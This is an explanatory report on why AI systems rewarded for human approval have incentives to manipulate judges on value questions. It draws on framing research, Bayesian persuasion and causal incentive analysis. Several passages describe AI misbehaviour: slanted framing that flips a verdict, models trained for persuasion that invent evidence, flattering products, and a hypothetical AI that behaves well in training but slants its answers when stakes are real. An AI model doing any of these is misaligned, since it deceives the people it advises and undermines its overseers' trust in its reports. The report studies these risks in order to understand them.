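# Manipulation incentives for AI systems that answer questions about human values

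## Value questions, framing and the people who judge the answers

An AI system has an incentive to manipulate when it is rewarded for winning a person's approval and can change what that person approves of. This incentive matters most for value questions, which concern what is good, right or worth wanting. Someone who asks an AI for the boiling point of ethanol can later check the answer with a thermometer. But if they ask whether to take a better-paid job far from their parents, no instrument can check the answer, and their own judgment may depend on whether the AI frames the choice as a matter of ambition or duty.

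People already ask AI systems questions about values. Some proposals for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want, also involve training the systems on human verdicts about values. Both uses involve a judge, the person or model whose verdict on an AI's answer decides the outcome or supplies the training reward. An AI can win over a judge by finding a better answer, or by describing the choice so that the judge likes the answer the AI already has. Telling these apart requires an account of what a value question contains and what would make an answer correct.

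### The town and its windfall

Suppose a town unexpectedly receives a large sum and must choose between spending it on its poorest residents now (option A) and investing it for later generations (option B). The council asks an AI which option is better. This question has a factual part, a conceptual part and a value part.

The factual part is what each option would do. It includes how many households the town could get out of debt this year, what the invested money would earn over fifty years, and whether the residents of 2075 will be richer than today's residents anyway. The forecasts may be poor, but the answers do not depend on anyone's opinion.

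The conceptual part is what the important words mean, which a household survey cannot show. A councillor might favour A on the principle that the town should help whoever is worst off. The principle does support A if "worst off" means the people with the lowest incomes today. But if the phrase covers everyone who will ever live in the town, and the only large employer will probably close in twenty years, then the worst off may not have been born yet, and the principle supports B.

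Careful people who accept the same forecasts and definitions still disagree about the value part, which is how much a benefit now should count against a benefit later.

These parts are easy to confuse, which gives an AI much room to influence the decision. An AI could state every forecast accurately, and so pass a fact-check, yet still decide the matter for the council by adopting one meaning of "worst off" without mentioning the other.

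The windfall is also an ambiguous value question, meaning one on which a person's considered verdict is close, unsettled or dependent on the question's framing. Many value questions are not ambiguous. If the options were to help the poorest residents or to build the mayor a second house, almost no wording would change the result.

### Framing and the disease problem

Framing is the choice of description, comparison or category used to present a question. "Option A spends the town's inheritance" and "option B keeps help from people who need it" could both be fair comments on the same pair of budgets, but they make different considerations salient. The more salient a consideration is, the more it stands out to the person deciding, and so the more weight it gets.

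The best-known demonstration comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In what people now call the disease problem, the students read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 students saw the options in terms of lives saved:

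- Under program A, 200 people will be saved.
- Under program B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will be.

In this group 72 per cent chose the certain option and 28 per cent chose the gamble. Another group of 155 students read the same story with the options in terms of deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people will die.
- Under program D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

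Here only 22 per cent chose the certain option, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. But if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. (These letters are the experiment's labels, not the town's options.) Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation starts from the idea that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds less than the one before. Leaving aside some complications about how people treat probabilities, saving 200 lives for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, because people value saving 200 more than a third as much as saving 600. With losses, the same effect favors the gamble. A certain loss of 400 lives feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, because 400 deaths hurt more than two-thirds as much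 as 600 do. By setting the reference point, the wording determines whether people avoid the risk or take it.

People also weigh losses more than gains of equal size, and those with an interest in the outcome know how to use this. Tversky and Kahneman cite a dispute over whether shops could pass on the cost of processing credit-card purchases. Card industry representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The prices would have been identical, but customers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount. In the town, treating the money as already belonging to the poorest residents makes B look like a loss, while treating it as already in the fund makes A look like one.

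The framing effect is probably smaller than the original numbers suggested. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reviews later estimates. When 36 research teams repeated the disease problem for a study published in 2014, they found an effect between 53 and 67 per cent of the original size. Gaines put a pandemic policy choice to 1,000 American survey respondents in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from 2020 were at least as large as the 2014 result, but none was as large as the original. Gaines's data give little support to the idea that people resist framing when a choice feels real to them. Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, although there were too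 few of them for a firm conclusion.

A more basic objection is that the two wordings are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out the 400 deaths, so the students may have been responding partly to missing information. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) varied how completely the options described good and bad outcomes, and found that these differences explained much of the variation in what people chose. But some effect remained even with complete descriptions. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and again found an effect. So requiring an AI to state both sides of every outcome would reduce the effect of framing but not remove it.

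The best estimate of how framing affects moral judgements in general, not just the disease problem, comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral case in positive and in negative terms. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out null ones.

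An effect of 0.22 is small, but whether it matters depends on how close the question is. This can be illustrated roughly by assuming that people's leanings on a question follow a bell curve. If opinion is evenly split, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations moves support for an option from about 46 to 54 per cent, which turns a minority into a majority. If 90 per cent of people favour the option, the same shift moves support from about 88 to 92 per cent, and the option keeps its majority. The useful quantity is the margin, which is how far a person's considered judgement favours one answer over the other. When the margin is wide, framing of this ordinary strength rarely changes the verdict.

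These averages do not show what share of people change their minds because of a frame. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for reading the results that way, since a difference between two groups can hide large differences between individuals and between kinds of moral question. The experiments also used wordings that the researchers chose in advance. None measured what happens when a capable system searches for the wording that works best on a particular judge.

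### Preferences that people construct while answering

These results could mean that people have settled preferences and that framing distorts their reports of them. A more radical reading is that on many questions people had no settled preference until someone asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic is closely associated with this view, and his paper *The construction of preference* (1995) sets out the evidence for it. It opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from a paper by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire.

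Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change how people give their answer but not how the options are described. One experiment that Slovic reviews involves a trade-off between sooner and later, as the town's problem does. Participants considered pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When they chose between the two, they took the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time. But when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they put a higher price on the later one 75 per cent of the time. More than half of the responses contradicted each other. The proposed explanation is that naming a price draws more attention to the amounts of money than choosing does.

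In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those values, only 4 per cent would choose the programme that saved more lives. A town that votes on its windfall and a town that puts a money value on each option might therefore reach opposite decisions, even with the same residents and facts.

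Slovic links these findings to salience. Different frames and ways of asking make different features of the options stand out, which brings different reasons to mind, and people build their preferences from those reasons.

He acknowledges some of the view's limits. It applies to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People don't construct their dislike of being burned, for example. Economists eventually eliminated these reversals in experimental markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a town choosing what to do with a windfall has none of those aids.

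If the view is right about even some of the value questions people ask, an adviser cannot simply find out what someone prefers and act on it. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who inform patients and then leave the decision to them. If patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor helps construct those preferences, and must do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. An AI that explains the windfall to the council is in much the same position.

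### What would make an answer correct?

Whether an AI can answer a value question truthfully depends on what would make the answer true. There are at least four candidates.

**The person's present opinion.** This standard defines the right answer for a councillor as whatever that councillor now thinks. That is a fact about the councillor's psychology, which an AI could get right or wrong. But the standard is a poor guide to what to do. An AI can meet it fully by repeating people's views back to them, and when a preference depends on how the question is worded, the standard gives two answers or none. Present opinion also reflects more than values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a record of someone's preferences mixes what they care about with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fashion, with no way to separate them from the record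 alone.

**The person's considered judgement** is the verdict they would hold after hearing the relevant facts and the main opposing framings, with time to think. An AI can report this too, but only as a prediction of what the councillor would conclude, which may contradict what the councillor says today. People can partly check such a prediction by going through the process and seeing what they conclude.

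Considered judgement sometimes produces a clear result. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73 per cent of respondents made a pair of choices that together left them strictly worse off than a pair that only 3 per cent picked. When the researchers added up the gambles and showed the combined options to a new group, all 86 people chose the better pair. In the disease problem, however, seeing both frames does not show which preference to give up. Considered judgement may therefore leave a question open, in which case the truthful report is that the person's verdict would stay divided.

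**What the person would want after idealised reflection.** The best-known version in writing on AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a very powerful AI. It is roughly what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B.

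Most cases are harder than Fred's, and Yudkowsky names three ways they can be. An extrapolation has spread when it could come out in several ways, muddle when the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance when the person today would find the result hard to recognise as their own. Where humanity's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open, and where the whole calculation is too chaotic, it should stop rather than guess. By this standard, an AI can report an answer about the windfall only if the extrapolation converges, and nobody in the town could check that answer. Yudkowsky recognises the danger when people make such judgments about each other. He thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because people are too ready to overrule others for their own good.

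The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealisation can provide an authoritative standard at all. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, and finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The windfall illustrates all three. Saying which changes would improve a councillor's judgement already requires a view of what good judgement is. One reasonable process of reflection might leave the councillor more moved by the poor and another more moved by the unborn, with no way to settle which one counts. And a councillor who waits to learn what an ideal self would decide is putting off a decision that someone has to make. Carlsmith thinks people cannot go on approximating such a self forever and have to create themselves by choosing, which would mean that some questions about values do not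 yet have an answer for an AI to report.

One position is that there is **a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks**. One version of it, as the essay *The despair of normative realism bot* describes it, requires facts that are in some sense over and above the facts about the natural world. If such facts exist, an AI could be right about the windfall while every resident was wrong. Humans would have to recognise that the AI was right, but framing effects are evidence against their reliability. McDonald and colleagues argue that if people reach opposite verdicts under two equivalent descriptions, and the verdicts cannot both be true, at least one is mistaken, even if nobody can say which. If there are no such facts, an AI that announces the moral truth about the windfall is making something up.

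From here on, this report uses considered judgement as its working standard. It allows an AI to correct someone, which present opinion does not, and people can at least approximate it in practice, which they cannot do with an ideal self or an independent moral truth. It also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and which framings are the main ones. Edelman and colleagues object similarly to attempts to define what people would prefer under "full information", because deciding what counts as full is itself a value judgement. The order of the arguments may also matter, since several studies have found that people judge the same moral cases differently when they meet them in a different order. Considered judgements differ between people, so a town may not have a single one. Whoever runs the process can also influence its outcome.

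### Three ways of answering to a judge

A protocol is the set of rules for how people ask an AI questions and how it answers, is challenged and is rewarded. Researchers have mostly studied three broad settings.

In training on human feedback, people compare two or more answers from a model and say which is better. Because human time is expensive, developers fit a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the predictor. If a rater prefers an answer that calls a windfall an "inheritance", the training data record the preference, but usually not whether the argument or the word persuaded the rater.

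An adviser is a single AI that, with no opponent, answers or argues to a judge. In experiments, researchers call this setting consultancy. The judge may ask questions and push back, but beyond what they already know, they hear the case for the other option only from the same AI.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to assess directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the system can give its answer without holding the debate.

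The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. A judge can easily apply this to their own example, a debate about where to go on holiday that depends on whether a passport will arrive in time. For the windfall, the instruction works for forecasts of debts and investment returns, but it does not define "true" for a disagreement over whether the living come first or the unborn count equally. Without further guidance, a judge will probably fall back on present opinion, which the debaters have spent the whole exchange trying to shape.

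## Why an AI rewarded for approval gains from choosing the frame

How much an AI can gain by shaping a judge's opinion depends on how close the question was to begin with. A small mathematical model of a judge shows why. It simplifies how people decide, but it expresses the incentive in numbers readers can check by hand.

### A judge who weighs two considerations

Suppose the judge is choosing between the town's two options, A (spend the windfall now) and B (invest it), and has a list of considerations. For each consideration i, dᵢ is A's advantage over B, which is negative where B does better. The salience weight wᵢ is the share of the judge's attention that the consideration gets, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is

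S = Σ wᵢdᵢ

In words, multiply each advantage by its weight and add up the results. A positive score favours A and a negative one favours B.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the score only sets the probability of each verdict. The judge picks A with probability σ(kS), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The number k describes how sharply the judge responds to the score. At k = 0 the verdict is a coin toss, and at a very high k the judge almost always picks the option that scores better.

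Say the windfall involves two considerations. A leads by 4 on relief for people in need today, and B leads by 4 on security for later residents, so d = (+4, −4). Let k be 5. In this judge's considered judgement, present need has a weight of 0.48 and the future 0.52. Then S = 0.48 × 4 − 0.52 × 4 = −0.16, and A wins 31 per cent of the time.

Now an AI argues for A. It opens with a family about to lose its home and describes the investment fund as money kept from people who need it. Both statements are true. If this moves 0.05 of the weight from the future to present need, without changing the options or forecasts, S becomes 0.53 × 4 − 0.47 × 4 = +0.24, and A wins 77 per cent of the time.

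The same frame has almost no effect on a judge who, on reflection, would give present need a weight of 0.8 and the future 0.2.

| Judge | Weights (present, future) | S | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close question, considered weights | 0.48, 0.52 | −0.16 | 31% |
| Close question, framed for A | 0.53, 0.47 | +0.24 | 77% |
| Clear question, considered weights | 0.80, 0.20 | +2.40 | over 99.99% |
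| Clear question, framed for A | 0.85, 0.15 | +2.80 | over 99.99% |

The frame raises S by 0.40 for both judges, but it barely changes the second judge's verdicts because that judge was already on the flat part of the curve. Framing against A would lower the second judge's S to 2.00, and A would still lose only about once in 20,000 verdicts. In this model, the margin is the size of S at the considered weights. Since the two considerations are 8 points apart, a frame makes the verdict a toss-up when it moves a share of the weight equal to the margin divided by 8, which is 0.02 for the first judge and 0.30 for the second. An AI therefore gains most from framing on questions where people's considered judgement is nearly balanced, and on those questions nobody can easily show that the verdict was wrong.

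If the AI gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, its average reward equals its chance of winning. The frame raises that chance from 0.31 to 0.77. To get the same increase honestly, the AI would have to find a version of A that did about a fifth more good for people in need, raising their advantage from 4 to roughly 4.8. Finding such a plan takes work and may be impossible, while changing a few words takes almost no work.

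An AI that recommends B has the same incentive to slant its description. It wins 69 per cent of the time if it describes the choice evenly, and 94 per cent if it moves 0.05 of the weight towards the future. The judge would favour B on reflection, but even-handed advice for B wins less often than slanted advice for the other option (69 against 77 per cent).

The choice of frame has more effect on a more consistent judge. When k is 1, the judge is noisy, and the frame moves A's chances only from 46 to 56 per cent. When k is 20, the frame moves them from 4 to 99 per cent, because the judge follows the weights closely, including those the AI has just changed.

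The size of the shift is invented and probably larger than a single ordinary frame would produce. On an evenly balanced question, the average effect that McDonald and colleagues found corresponds to less than 0.01 of the weight in this model, although an AI that searched for the best wording might have a larger effect.

The model holds the advantages fixed, but the wording in the disease problem changed how good or bad each outcome looked, which is closer to changing d than w. The model also assumes that considered weights exist, which may be false where people construct their preferences while answering. The judge never grows suspicious of a slanted answer, and the model includes only one AI, whereas an opposing debater could try to move the weights back.

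### Persuading a fully rational judge

A speaker can sway a judge even when the judge insists on true statements and keeps the speaker's motives in mind. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a courtroom judge.

The judge initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. She wants the correct verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

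The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 per cent if an investigation settles every case with certainty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty test as guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant who tests as guilty is therefore guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

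This works because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in guilt reaches one half. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires only that her beliefs average out to the original 30 per cent. Out of 100 cases, the prosecutor raises her belief to the threshold in 60 and lets it fall to zero in the other 40. He loses no convictions by letting it fall, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone.

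An adviser could treat the council in the same way. Suppose the council will choose B, investing the windfall, only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that the town's large employer will close within twenty years, and it initially puts the chance at 30 per cent. An adviser rewarded when the council picks B could recommend a forecasting method that catches every real closure but also gives a false alarm in three of every seven cases where the employer stays open. Even if the adviser reported every result truthfully, councils in this position would choose B 60 per cent of the time.

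The result holds only under certain conditions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that a prosecutor who always claimed guilt would not persuade a rational judge who knew of that policy, because the judge would learn nothing from the claim. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide a result once he has it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same case to show the value of committing to an investigation before knowing what it will find. A trained AI is in a similar position, because its habits of looking things up and reporting them are set before any particular council asks. But the council will rarely know those habits as well as the judge knows the investigation, and a judge who does not know how the evidence was chosen is easier to mislead.

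Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing two sides' preferences closer together can reduce the information that passes between them, so an AI whose preferences mostly match the council's does not always cause less trouble than one whose preferences differ more.

### Persuasion by interpreting known facts

The prosecutor still needs an uncertain fact, such as the defendant's guilt, but much of the disagreement about the windfall remains after everyone has the same facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a form of persuasion closer to framing, in which the persuader adds no information and only offers a way to interpret what the audience already knows.

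In their example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the same chance applied to all five companies, as it did in the example, the investor should expect the sixth to succeed with a probability of 4/7, or 57 per cent. But the entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies are relevant. That would make the probability 4/5, or 80 per cent.

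The investor picks the reading that makes the record more likely. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60 under the true reading and 1/12 under the entrepreneur's. The record is five times as likely under the false reading because the entrepreneur chose that reading after seeing the record. An adviser that wanted the town to invest could do the same by starting the history of the town's earlier funds in the year the losses stopped.

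Framing has a limit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the better an interpretation fits what people already believe, the less it can change their minds, because it makes the facts unsurprising. A persuader therefore has to give up some fit to change minds further. More data does not necessarily protect the audience, because a long, noisy record gives the persuader more places to claim that something changed. Persuaders also do better when they can privately tailor a message to each person's beliefs. A newspaper has to give the whole town one story about the windfall, but an AI that talks to each councillor separately can give each a different one.

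The results depend on people being able to judge interpretations but not come up with their own, and on people not accounting for the persuader's freedom to choose a story after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results still hold if the audience is more sceptical of biased persuaders.

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) provides experimental evidence, with people as both advisers and investors. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company that had changed its chief executive once. The adviser sent the investor a story about when the change happened and how likely success was before and after it. Only the likelihood of success after the change mattered for the investor's forecast. Some advisers earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if pessimistic, and some if accurate, and investors did not know which kind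 of adviser they had.

In Barron and Fries's experiment, biased advisers moved investors' beliefs in the direction that paid the adviser, even when investors knew that the adviser had seen no information they hadn't. Advisers also adjusted the parts of the story that did not affect their pay so that the whole would fit the record better. In one round, investors saw an adviser's story beside the true account and picked the adviser's story as closer to the truth 49 per cent of the time. Barron and Fries also tested three changes to the setting that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

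These investors were answering a factual question, and the experimenters could compare their beliefs with a known process. A value question has no such record for a frame to fit. The nearest equivalent is probably how well the frame fits a person's other convictions. Someone who believes a town should repay what it owes will naturally see the windfall as a debt to families who paid taxes through hard years, and someone who thinks of the town as a household will naturally see it as savings.

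Interpretation can also help people. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion on the audience into two parts. The information component is what people gain from moving from their own reading of the facts to the true one, and the framing component is what they gain or lose by moving from the true reading to the persuader's. An adviser could leave the council better informed than before but with a slanted view. If the council only compares its understanding before and after, it will notice the improvement and may miss the slant.

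### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The weight model gives the size of the incentive for one invented judge. A causal influence diagram can show more generally whether a training setup has the incentive. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and it marks the AI's decision, the things that decision might affect, and the utility, which is whatever the training maximises.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced a test for whether an AI has reason to influence some variable X on the way to its utility: whether a chain of arrows in a causal diagram runs from its decision through X to its utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates this with a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He cares how green the grass is, and the sprinkler affects the grass, so he has an incentive to control the grass. He would also like to control the weather,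 but the sprinkler doesn't affect it, so by this test he has no incentive to control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the ability to influence the variable matters. Under an earlier definition, a chess program would have had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

An AI's answer can change the judge's salience weights, which affect the verdict and therefore the AI's reward. To test whether an AI has an incentive to control a variable, Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that it makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through that variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. In the windfall case, the first copy of the answer would affect the judge only by changing the weights, and the second would carry the forecasts and everything else.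 Replacing a neutral first copy with a slanted one raises A's chances from 31 to 77 per cent, so the AI has an incentive to control the weights.

This is an influence incentive, meaning that the reward makes changing the judge's beliefs, attention or values a way to score higher, whether or not the AI intends it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to a system that recommends posts. The posts change the user's state of mind, which affects how the user responds to later posts. A system trained on the sum of all its rewards therefore has an incentive to make the user easier to please.

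How an AI can gain from manipulation depends on the length of time over which its training counts rewards. *MONA* (2025) proves that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, trained by reward over a series of steps, has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's training method removes the incentive to control later steps, but the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for the present one. If an AI advises the council for ten years and its training counts rewards from all ten, it could gain by slowly changing what councillors care about. An AI that answers once can gain only from how it presents that answer, though in the worked example the presentation was enough to reverse the likely verdict.

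The diagrams do not measure how strong an incentive is. Someone also has to decide what to put in them, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate cleanly. Calling the windfall an "inheritance" might change a councillor's beliefs about who owns the money, what the councillor cares about, or both. A larger limitation is that useful advice must also change the judge's beliefs. The chain of arrows is the same whether an AI tells the council about a real risk or exaggerates it, so the test can find opportunities for manipulation but cannot identify manipulation itself.

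### Where the pressure comes from

An AI could come to slant its answers because training selected for slanted answers, because slanted answers make money, or because the AI is pursuing a particular outcome. These causes can occur together, but each needs a different remedy.

Training makes the kinds of answers that judges prefer more common, even if no one plans it. If councillors slightly prefer answers that open with a struggling family, the model will open that way more often. This happens whether the model represents the judge's psychology or has only picked up a habit that earns approval.

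Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, observed this kind of selection directly. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger model played the juror and reported its belief in conviction after each of three turns. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for the change in that belief, and was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence. When the juror began at 10 per cent, one model raised its belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Over the same training, invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six.

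Honest methods were also effective. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies and found that, after allowing for differences between cases and prompts, logical appeals, misrepresentation and false information were among those most closely associated with large changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the models judged some to be true, and models from later in training were worse at spotting the same fabrications.

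The experiment used an AI juror and factual cases, so it is only indirect evidence about people and values. But Wei and colleagues' list of acceptable strategies includes anchoring, or setting a reference point so that later judgements stay near it. Tversky and Kahneman's students changed their choices when the reference point moved. A developer who penalised every strategy on the forbidden list might stop the fabrications but leave this kind of framing untouched, or even encourage it, because it would be one of the effective methods left.

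Commercial reward acts on whole products, because a company that tracks satisfaction scores, subscriptions and time spent will keep the versions of its system that do well on them, even if it never used those numbers in training. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that leads users into a long series of videos, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. With value questions, the versions that do well are probably those that please the user. A councillor who leans towards A and hears A described as the compassionate choice will likely rate the conversation well and come back, and so will a colleague who leans towards B and hears it described as the responsible one. Such a product would slant its answers towards whichever option each customer already favoured.

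An AI with its own aim would behave differently. Suppose it wanted the town to build up a large fund, perhaps because it expected to manage the money. It would slant its answers towards B for every councillor, including those who would have been happier to hear the case for A. It would seek the judge's approval only as a means to the fund. Changing how developers reward such a system might not help, because it could give balanced answers during training and slanted ones when the fund was really at stake.

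### A reward is not yet a goal

A serious objection to inferring a model's behaviour from its rewards is that a model rewarded for approval need not end up seeking it. Rewards adjust a model during training, but they do not give it a matching desire. The model might have learned to be accurate because accurate answers usually earned approval, or it might have picked up habits that serve no single goal.

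The objection is right about goals. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive by what raises the reward during training, and they stress that a system may not act on it. The system may have had too little data, training or capacity, or it may have settled on a strategy that was good enough. Carey and colleagues say that analysing incentives predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and that it assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model trained to imitate human writing will imitate some manipulative writing. Showing that a given AI manipulates people therefore requires observing its behaviour as well as examining its reward, and much of the evidence about AI advisers comes from such observation.

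The weight model assumes only that some answers win more often than others and that training makes winning answers more common. It doesn't require the AI to have a goal, so an AI that doesn't have the judge's approval as a goal can still learn the habits that win it.

Framing may also emerge more easily in training than other kinds of manipulation, because training can only reinforce behaviour that a model sometimes shows. If a model never invents evidence, training cannot reward it for doing so. But every answer about the windfall has to mention something first and call the money something, so every batch of answers already contains different frames for a judge to prefer. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it suggests that limited exploration, a common reason why models don't learn to exploit an incentive, is only a weak obstacle here.

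Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. If so, changing the reward is worthwhile, although it would not address manipulation that a model copied from people or an aim it already had.

### Accidental corruption and deliberate manipulation

Even an AI that sincerely tries to help might distort people's values. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of AIs that manipulate on purpose.

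Dai's argument about accidents starts from a known weakness of machine-learning systems. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on an adversarial example, an input altered to fool it. It can also fail on inputs that are unlike its training data. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their reactions may be close to arbitrary. A helpful AI could take them outside it by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or by offering pleasures that some part of them cannot resist. It could also, at their request, produce moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong.

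Searching for what people like best could have the same effect. If the council asks an AI for the account of the windfall that councillors find most convincing, and the AI tries thousands of versions, the highest-scoring version may be the clearest, or it may exploit a quirk in how councillors react. The AI could not tell which from the score alone.

One objection is that values cannot be mistaken as a classifier can, because there is no separate truth for them to miss. Dai answers that people's reactions far outside the conditions in which their values make sense should not count as what they really value. A similar answer is possible without assuming a moral truth, because a person's considered judgement can also overrule their first reaction. Another objection is that people, unlike classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition is wrong, and that such reasoning has coped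 well with a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that this check often works against human persuaders, though some people do join cults. He doubts that it would hold up against much stronger optimisation, because intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction.

The second problem arises when some AIs serve people who would benefit from changing what others value. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because they can measure success. A firm that wants to manage the town's fund can check whether the council voted for B, and its AI can learn from the result. The council's AI has to work out whether councillors would have voted the same way on reflection, and whether each message they received was manipulation or a fair point. Blocking every outside message would stop the manipulation but also cut councillors off from arguments they need.

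Dai also claims that AIs with simple goals have an advantage over AIs that serve people with complex and uncertain values. Someone who is sure that the fund should be as large as possible loses nothing by telling an AI to filter out every opposing argument. A councillor who thinks their view of the poor or the unborn may be wrong has to stay open to such arguments to have a chance of correcting it, which also leaves them open to manipulation.

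The argument about incentives is plausible, but Dai supports it with reasoning, not evidence of such contests. Well-designed AIs might cooperate instead of competing over people's values, and perhaps agree to merge their goals. Dai replies that the terms of any merger would reflect each side's existing power, which would again favour the side with the simpler goal. The claim is strongest where the attacker can measure success by counting votes, but the defender has no agreed way to find out what people would have decided without the pressure.

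## Telling manipulation from honest persuasion, and measuring it

To protect the council, an AI would have to tell manipulation from fair points, and it couldn't do this just by looking for influence, because every answer is framed in some way. A surgeon describing an operation can mention the 90 per cent of patients who survive or the 10 per cent who die, and some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear about survival. Giving both figures doesn't remove the framing, because one of them has to come first. People also want good advice to influence them. A program that chooses the order of students' maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change their understanding of maths.

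Choosing a frame on purpose can be manipulative, even though framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares this to bumping into people on a packed subway train. Jones will inevitably bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an AI has to call the windfall something, but that doesn't make it fair to pick whichever name will win the person over.

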